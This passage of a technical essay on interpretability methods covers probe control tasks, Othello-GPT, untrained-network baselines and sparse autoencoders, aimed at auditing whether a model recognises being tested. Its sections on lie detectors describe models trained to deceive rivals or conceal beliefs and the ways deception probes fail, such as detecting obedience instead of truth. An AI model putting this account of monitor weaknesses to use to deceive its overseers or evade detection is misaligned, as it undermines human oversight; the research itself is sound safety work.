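| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 142 | | 476 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. The final accuracies are equal, but sending the labels takes more than three times as many bits with set B.

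Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, and layer 0 holds the word vectors before context is added.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
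| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At layer 0, eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten produced a longer code for the random tags. The code length for the real tags hardly depended on the design, ranging from 163 to 173.

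A second version, the variational code, includes the probe's weights in the description length and removes units that add more length than they save. At layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but kept 272 and 260 for the random ones. Researchers using this version don't have to choose the probe's size in advance.

Code length does not show what information the probe used. Layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2 for the real tags, but also for the random ones, so some of its advantage may come from words being easier to identify there. If every test in the data has an exam layout, a probe that reads layout will have a very short code. Code length can therefore reveal a probe that succeeds through extensive memorising, but not one that uses an easy shortcut.

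### Othello-GPT: a probe that failed because of its labels

A property can also look hard to read because the researcher's labels do not match the way the network stores it. The clearest example comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network received only the list of moves and learned to predict a legal next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, which raised the question of whether it kept track of the board.

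Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than the 27.6% at the same layer of a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% with random weights, so it was not simply computing the board from the moves. They concluded that the trained network represented the board non-linearly.

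*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda came to doubt this. He found a neuron that responded to one arrangement of colours on odd moves and to the reverse arrangement on even moves. He then trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exactly opposite. The network predicts moves for both players, so a disc's role depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move.

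A little algebra shows why the original linear probe failed. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is

$$c = m\,p.$$

On odd moves $p$ is $+1$, so $c = m$ and a linear probe works. On even moves $c = -m$, and the same probe works with its sign reversed. Over all moves, if the four combinations of $m$ and $p$ are equally common, $c$ is uncorrelated with both, and no weighted sum of the two predicts it better than a constant. A hidden layer can compute the product $mp$. Nanda suspects that the larger probe did this, in which case it took the information from the network but did the last step of the computation itself.

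In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained one linear probe on all moves, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty".

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

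The two linear probes have the same number of weights. With the new labels, the linear probe beat the larger one at every layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5%. Adding the probe's directions to the activations also changed the network's moves as predicted.

If a larger probe beats a linear one by a wide margin, the researcher should reconsider the labels before concluding that the representation is non-linear. A quick check is to split the data by a variable that might reverse the label's meaning, fit a linear probe to each part, and compare the directions. Nanda and colleagues say that "linear" always depends on how one defines the property. A neuron that stores the square of a distance is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which appears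 in Newton's law of gravity.

### When two labels agree on all the training data

A probe can also do well on its training labels by learning something else that is correlated with them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game where this can happen. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the correct answer are opposites in conversations with rivals but identical in conversations with allies, so a "truth probe" trained on the ally conversations is also an "answer probe".

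Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave rivals the wrong answer every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. An auditor who used only the first probe might wrongly infer that the model had learned to hide the truth.

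The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples and on labelled rival conversations, and Jayabahu did not test how much each difference contributed. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. Training on ally conversations does not always produce an answer probe, because the training data do not determine which property the probe will follow. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969.

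In a related experiment, Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using several different system prompts. For one prompt, a probe trained on that prompt's ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained under another prompt and reused without refitting had 0.986. Both had classified the held-out ally conversations perfectly, so more test data of that kind would not have distinguished them. Refitting the probe for each prompt or training stage can therefore itself produce differences in the results.

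### Lie detectors that measure obedience

Lie detection on less artificial data has the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models. Half were correct answers from the ordinary assistant, and half were false answers the same models gave while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Because the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false, the researchers also placed both answers to each question after the same character prompt.

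A separate test checked whether probes detect truth or obedience to instructions. A typical item asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

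| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and false answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt (129,776 responses) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
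| New probe: facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the obedience test, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance, and the eighth ranked answers backwards on the character data (0.196 with each answer after its own prompt). The probe with by far the most training data had the lowest score. All of these probes are linear, so size does not explain the differences. The probes also read different tokens, but von Klinski and colleagues regard the comparison mainly as one of training data. To build the new probe, they took the facts in the first row and added a third topic. They also included questions where obeying the system prompt means giving the wrong answer, to separate obedience from truthfulness.

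The new probe's perfect score on the obedience test is expected, since its training data were designed for that. Its score after the character prompt is better evidence, but there too the true answer goes against the instruction and is the one the model is less likely to give, and the new training data had already dealt with both of those correlates. There are probably other correlates. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 after the character prompt.

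The labels matter too. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant would say. A probe that tracks what the character believes would score badly on these labels, even though it would be measuring something real.

### Choosing what to shift

Testing a probe on shifted data is only useful if the shift breaks the link between the label and whatever correlated feature the probe is likely to have learned instead. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lie prompts used one role-play template, and all the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The test changed the topic but not the template, so the probe may only have recognised the template. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists correlates that earlier truth and deception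 probes had picked up, including negation, how probable the text is, deception-related scenarios and writing style. Researchers can use that list to decide what to vary.

For safety, the most important shift is from lies that a prompt requests to lies that a model has learned to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this by training 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They confirmed from the models' written reasoning that the models held the beliefs they denied. Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where chance is 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that appeared in that reasoning.

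In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. AUROC would not reveal such an error because it does not depend on a threshold. An auditor who wants to use a probe as an alarm needs to set the threshold on separate data and then report both error rates.

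There may be no single training set that covers every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variance in its performance. The best general-purpose probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper bound, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that it can be reached if the type of deception is known beforehand.

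### An order of choices

Someone training a probe for "this prompt is a test" could proceed in this order:

1. **Start with the labels and data.** Include examples in which the usual signs of a test, such as an exam layout or an instruction to follow a format, go with ordinary use instead.
2. **Set aside two kinds of held-out data.** Use one for tuning, with whole templates and sources kept out of training. Reserve the other, in which the suspected correlates are reversed, for a single final test. Tuning on data just like the training set can mislead: for two of the earlier lie detectors, it would have selected layers 4 and 5, whereas a separate role-play dataset pointed to layers 22 and 36.
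3. **Fit a linear probe with a penalty on large weights.** Choose the strength of the penalty by the loss on the tuning data. Dropout is a poor substitute for a smaller probe, as Hewitt and Liang found.
4. **If the linear probe fails, question the labels.** Fit it separately on parts of the data and check whether the directions reverse, as they did in Othello.
5. **Only then add a small hidden layer.** Compare code lengths as well as accuracies, on the real labels and on control labels. If the larger probe needs nearly as many bits for the real labels as for the control labels, its accuracy is weak evidence that the property is easy to read.
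6. **Freeze the probe and its threshold before the final test.** If it fails, train a new probe on half of the shifted data and test it on the other half, a check that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses to estimate an upper bound. Success would mean that the two classes are still separable and that the original probe had learned the wrong direction. The new probe may have found a shortcut of its own, however, so its score is not an estimate of how well a detector would work in use.

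An auditor who only needs an alarm can be less strict about the probe's size and choose whichever probe does best on shifted data. The auditor then has to measure the alarm's error rates on a different dataset, because the shifted data was already used to choose the probe.

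## Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

A probe can outperform its control task and stay accurate on shifted data even if training did not give the network the property. The untrained-network baseline checks for this by repeating the whole analysis, with the same prompts and labels, on a copy of the network with random weights. That copy has learned nothing about exams or language, so whatever the method finds there comes from the input, the architecture or the method itself.

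Untrained networks often score far above chance. A study that compares its trained network only with chance will therefore credit training with too much.

### What random weights leave intact

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that different prompts produce different activations also covers random initialisation, so an untrained network almost surely preserves all the information in its prompt. Much of that information stays easy to decode. A random square matrix is invertible with probability one, so if a layer only multiplied activations by such a matrix, every linear probe on its input would have an equivalent linear probe on its output, as with the coordinate changes Lee and Kondor describe. Real layers are non-linear, and attention mixes positions, so the equivalence is only approximate. But the residual stream carries each token's starting vector forward and adds the random layers' output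 to it.

Methods that train nothing also benefit from this check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes one that looks for concepts in the raw coordinates of activations. On a score where chance is 0.5, three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and their random copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The random copies reproduced 36% to 52% of the trained models' margin above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. The search for individual readable concepts separated the trained models from their random copies much better. Of 175 concepts, it found none in two of the random copies and 11 in the third.

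An untrained network can preserve the input better than a trained one. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) added a vector to a model's activations at one place in a list and trained a probe to locate it. Far from the list, the probe did worse on the pretrained model than on random networks.

### Where the baseline came from

Fitting a classifier to a fixed random network is an old technique called reservoir computing. It became a check on sentence probing in 2018, when *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with LSTMs that still had their initial random weights. Zhang and Bowman fitted a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict parts of speech, and varied the number of labelled sentences used to train it. The table gives the accuracy at each network's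 best layer, alongside the accuracy of a rule that gives every word its most common tag.

| Labelled sentences | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model trained on 63 million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 50,000) | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the labels, training the network improved the classifier's score by about 3 points. With 1% of them, it improved the score by 20 points, and the untrained LSTM did worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier recovered the neighbouring words from the activation and memorised the tags for each combination, which requires many labels. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word. The classifiers did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one, so the trained networks' advantage on grammar could not come from storing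 the words better.

Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation models was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained LSTMs (93.7% against 90.5%), so it may not reflect anything the models learned from translating.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classification. The simplest kind shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after.

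The simple derivative maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights remained. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. In maps from Integrated Gradients, which multiplies derivatives by the input, a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. The pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost immediately, but someone judging by eye would have missed that change.

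None of these methods fits parameters of its own, so a parameter-free method needs the baseline as much as a probe does.

The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps picked out the right object for the trained network and looked different for the random one. In an image with a single object, the object's edges and the relevant pixels largely coincide, so a method has little opportunity to go wrong. The same could happen with prompts. If exam wording is the only thing that distinguishes the tests, a trained and an untrained network may look alike on those prompts and differ on others.

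### Running the comparison

A fair comparison treats the random network exactly as the original analysis treated the trained one:

1. Build a network with the same architecture and tokeniser, give it random weights, and run the same prompts through it.
2. Fit the probe, lens or dictionary again from scratch, with the same tuning. A probe carried over from the trained network would fail on the random one simply because the directions differ, and the trained network would appear to win.
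3. If the original analysis reported the best of 32 layers, take the best of 32 on the random network as well.
4. Repeat with at least 20 draws of the weights, because a single draw can be unusual.
5. Score the input embeddings alone, before any layer has acted on them.

Repeating the analysis on an untrained network takes little extra compute for a probe but can double the compute for an SAE. Training SAEs on a single version of a 6.9-billion-parameter model can take about 70 hours on one GPU.

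There are several ways to randomise a network, and each keeps some features of the original. If the method scores higher on the trained network than on a randomised one, the features they share cannot fully explain the higher score.

| Comparison network | Rival explanation that a win removes |
|---|---|
| Fresh weights from the model's usual initialisation | The architecture and the fitted part produce the score without training |
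| Weights redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The trained weights differ from fresh ones only in scale |
| Trained weights shuffled within a layer | The set of weight values matters, but not their arrangement |
| Random layers with the trained embeddings kept | The trained word vectors already made the property readable |
| One block redrawn, the rest kept | The other blocks are enough without this one |
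| A partly trained checkpoint | Earlier training had already produced the result |

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of saliency methods, gives shuffling the weights as an alternative to redrawing them. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained input embeddings and final normalisation and redraws only the blocks between them. Some of its runs reset the scaling factors inside the blocks to 1, as ordinary initialisation does, and the others redraw those too. Both sets of runs vary the size of the random weights, which affects the baseline. If the weights are very small, the layers add almost nothing and every layer's activation is practically the input embedding, whereas with large weights the random additions can swamp the embedding. A researcher should therefore report the size of the weights along with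 the score.

For language models, a control network that keeps the trained embeddings is usually stricter than one with random embeddings. The vectors for "exam" and "quiz" are probably similar after training, so a probe that has seen only one of the words may still recognise the other. With random embeddings the two vectors are unrelated, so a probe that does better on the trained model may show only that training produced good word vectors. An auditor who claims that the model detects at layer 15 that it is being tested needs the control with trained embeddings.

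Shuffling the labels does not replace any of these comparisons, because it only tests whether the score is better than chance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses language models to predict brain recordings, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Random-weight models test whether training adds anything beyond what the architecture, the tokeniser and the fitted read-out already provide. An analysis can easily score above chance even when training adds nothing.

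An average over layers can also hide where the networks differ. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for a trace of memorised text in Pythia-70M. Averaged over the layers, the effect was 0.323 in the trained model and 0.188, nearly three fifths as large, in a copy with random weights. But the random copy's effect peaked at 0.327 after the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, where the trained model still had 0.241. The comparison therefore supports claiming a trace of memorised text in the deep layers, but undermines basing that claim on the average. It used seven text sequences, so the exact fractions deserve little weight.

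### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs are a harder case than probes because they have no labels to predict. Researchers usually judge them by how well they reconstruct activations and by whether their features look interpretable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those measures distinguish a trained network from a random one.

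They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. The first was the model at step 0, before any training. For the second, they redrew all the weights from normal distributions matched to the trained matrices. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also built a negative control by replacing the input embeddings with fresh noise at every position, so a word no longer had a consistent vector.

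Automated interpretability scoring begins with a language model reading passages in which a feature is active and writing an explanation of the feature. A model then uses the explanation to judge new examples, and the score is the AUROC of its judgments. In detection, the model decides whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that do.

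In many settings, the trained and randomised networks had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction quality. On Pythia-410M, the interpretability scores did not distinguish them. The similarity remained when Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs for two models on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when they varied the dictionary on Pythia-160M from 16 to 128 times the model's width. On Pythia-1B, a tiny dictionary reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores, so those scores are also a poor guide to SAE quality.

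The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, using the entropy of its activations over the vocabulary. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and the entropy rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. They propose this as a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. The ranges below come from the randomly sampled features they published for Pythia-6.9B, two from every fourth layer.

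| Network | Sampled features | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 8, from layers 16–28 | 0.41–0.74 | 0.63–0.96 |
| Step 0 | 8, from layers 16–28 | 0.00–0.14 | 0.70–0.97 |
| Noise as input | 4, from layers 0 and 4 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.46–0.57 |

The untrained network's features score higher on average, 0.87 against 0.79, because they are simpler. One at layer 28 fires on "old", which is easy to explain and check. In the trained network, a feature at layer 20 fires on parts of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Some of the trained network's features also have poor explanations. One at layer 28 is active in passages about Procter & Gamble, but its automatic explanation describes fragments of words and scores only 0.71.

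The last row shows why entropy alone cannot measure abstraction. Features that fire on noise have high entropy because they respond to many tokens, but there is no pattern to explain. The trained network differs in that some of its features have both high entropy and a good explanation. Eight features per network are too few to estimate averages, but the full comparison shows the same pattern, with features becoming more complex in later layers of the trained network but not in those of the randomised ones.

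A short calculation shows how an SAE can find sparse features in a random network. Suppose the input vectors are sums of a few directions from a larger set, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. After a random layer $W$,

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the coefficients $z$ are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still recover them. Heap and colleagues also passed Gaussian noise through small random networks with a non-linear layer, and the outputs looked nearly as sparse as those from structured input. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

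The first version of the study, from 2025, had the title "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The second version, with the current title, limits the claim to the metrics and says explicitly that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones. The entropy results support this narrower claim. So does an earlier experiment by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who found a dictionary much less interpretable when the one-layer transformer under study had random weights. For an audit, a high average interpretability score is thus no evidence that an SAE's "test" feature reflects anything the model learned. The auditor should check whether the feature fires on tests that share no vocabulary, and whether any feature of a random copy does equally well. (Randomising parts of the dictionary instead of the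 network, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is a separate test.)

### Stating the alternative and the uncertainty

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions with a standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. It lists reports that saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even alignments fitted to interventions have produced plausible explanations for random networks. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the easy cases, but it leaves effects that are well above chance yet typical of a random network.

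The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a named alternative. The researcher chooses a measure of fit $T$, such as probe accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ networks drawn from the alternative. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1},$$

where the numerator adds one to the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

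*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probes, using 100 random networks for each. The first probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The second predicts parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third predicts the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. This fell to 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network.

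That last figure can be large even when the gap is small, because it divides the gap by the variation between random copies, which may be tiny. *The Dead Salmons* describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. A small p-value likewise means only that random weights rarely match the score. Researchers should also report the gap in the original units, and resample the prompts to see how much the gap depends on the choice of prompts.

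*The Dead Salmons* answers the objection that better methods would solve these problems without new statistics. It argues that many of these methods, such as probes of limited capacity, are already statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. That seems right for probes. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. It also calls beating a random network "a low bar".

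Outperforming random networks is weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations can do it. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example in which a network copies its input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that uses only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that uses only $B$. Setting $A$ to 0 in the full network shows that the first explanation is incomplete, because the output still follows $X$ through $B$. Comparison with random networks could not have revealed this, so the paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit and say which alternatives their evidence excludes.

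### Reading a tie and a win

Suppose an auditor trains a probe for "this prompt is a test" at layer 15 of two models that happen to have the same embeddings. Half the prompts are tests, and 200 prompts are held out for scoring. The auditor also fits probes to the averaged input embeddings and to 20 copies with random layers. These made-up accuracies are percentages:

| | Input embeddings | Random layers: mean (range) | Trained layers | p-value |
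|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 84 (81–86) | 85 | 0.29 |
| Model B | 80 | 84 (81–86) | 95 | 0.048 |

For model A, five of the 20 random copies score 85% or more, which gives a p-value of 6/21. The one-point lead is also smaller than the sampling error, which is about 2.5 points with 200 prompts. This tie refutes the claim that training the layers produced the 85% accuracy, since untrained layers support the same accuracy. It doesn't refute the claim that the information is present, because the probe is right far more often than chance on new prompts. Most of the information the probe needs was already in the words. *The Dead Salmons* similarly warns, about its part-of-speech result, that layers that fail the test may contain plenty of grammatical information from the embeddings.

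The tie also doesn't prove that model A learned nothing about tests. Its trained layers might represent them in a different way that gives the same score with this probe and this much data. The auditor could repeat the comparison with fewer labels, which widened the gap from 3 points to 20 in Zhang and Bowman's results. If the trained layers still have no advantage, either with fewer labels or on prompts with misleading vocabulary, the auditor has good reason to drop the claim.

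For model B, no random copy comes close to 95%. Training made the label 11 points easier to read from the model's layers than from random ones, and the trained embeddings cannot explain the difference because the random copies have them too. But, like high selectivity, this result does not show that the model uses the information.

Model B may also beat a random network simply because it understands text and the random network does not. Any competent language model may separate exam questions from casual requests, whether or not it represents anything about its own situation. Comparing model B with a second trained model helps to test this explanation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers. The same probe design reached 0.72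 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had only read the prompts. Much of the larger model's score therefore reflected how ambiguous the prompts were, and part of the remaining gap may exist because the larger model read them in more detail. If a small model's activations predicted "test" as well as model B's do, the auditor could say that the prompts look like tests to a trained language model, but would have no evidence of anything specific to model B.

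## Testing whether a trained dictionary beats a random one

To test whether training a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary matters, a researcher can fix part of the dictionary at random values, train the rest, and check whether the SAE scores lower on the usual measures than a fully trained one. If it doesn't, a high score is no evidence that an SAE has learned the network's own features. This test keeps the trained network and randomises part of the method, whereas comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows what training added to the network.

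### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. In the original design, training minimises

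$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big],$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest for each token, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

The loss contains no labels. A language model usually adds them afterwards, from passages on which each feature is active.

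Training an SAE without labels still assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed list. An SAE returns such a list whether or not the network works that way. Even if it does, the wrong list can have a lower loss. Suppose a network stores "test" and "exam layout" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and that the two always occur together in the SAE's training text. The activation is then $f_1+f_2$. An SAE with a separate feature for each has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with one merged feature along $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ rebuilds the activation equally well with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and whoever labels it may call it "test". Devbunova found the same confusion in a probe, but here it arises without labels in training.

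### Recovering features that the researchers planted

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, begins with artificial activations, for which the researchers know the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with random positive weights. To match the data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. They scored reconstruction mainly by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

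When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. TopK recovered 99.9%. The researchers then varied how often each direction occurred, from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

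A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. With 3,200 directions crowded into 100 dimensions, many other sets of directions can also approximate the activations. The paper argues that the right features should be even harder to find in real activations, because those features are correlated. But real models are also much wider, so their features interfere less with one another. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

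Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, obtained better recovery on a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, many in hierarchies. Chanin paired each SAE feature with a different known feature and found an average cosine similarity between 0.56 and 0.79 for nearly all the trained SAEs. On the same benchmark, *Sanity Checks* reports averages from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the design and the number of active features. The two papers average over different pairs, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both suggest that recovery is partial and depends heavily on the settings.

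The bias towards common features matters for evaluation awareness. Ordinary web text rarely contains signs that a model is being tested, so an SAE trained on it may have no feature for being tested even if the network represents it. The absence of such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent being tested.

### Freezing parts of the dictionary

No one knows the true features of a real language model. The second half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compares fully trained SAEs with three kinds that have random parts, on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B:

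- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide which inputs activate a feature stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

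All three still learn many parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, the dictionary has 73,728 features, so the encoder and decoder have about 170 million weights each, and freezing one still leaves about 170 million to train.

The researchers scored each SAE on three tasks besides reconstruction. For interpretability, they used a detection test like Heap and colleagues', which checks a feature's automatically generated description against new passages. For sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two classes of text, such as two professions, and measured how accurately it classified them. For causal editing, they swapped feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and tested whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French.

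In the headline comparison, frozen SAEs come close to or match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, each frozen score comes from the best frozen SAE for that task, and no single one achieved all three. The probing score comes from an SAE with a frozen decoder and the editing score from one with a soft-frozen decoder. The table below gives the results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token.

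| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions matched to the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
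| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

### What each near-tie rules out

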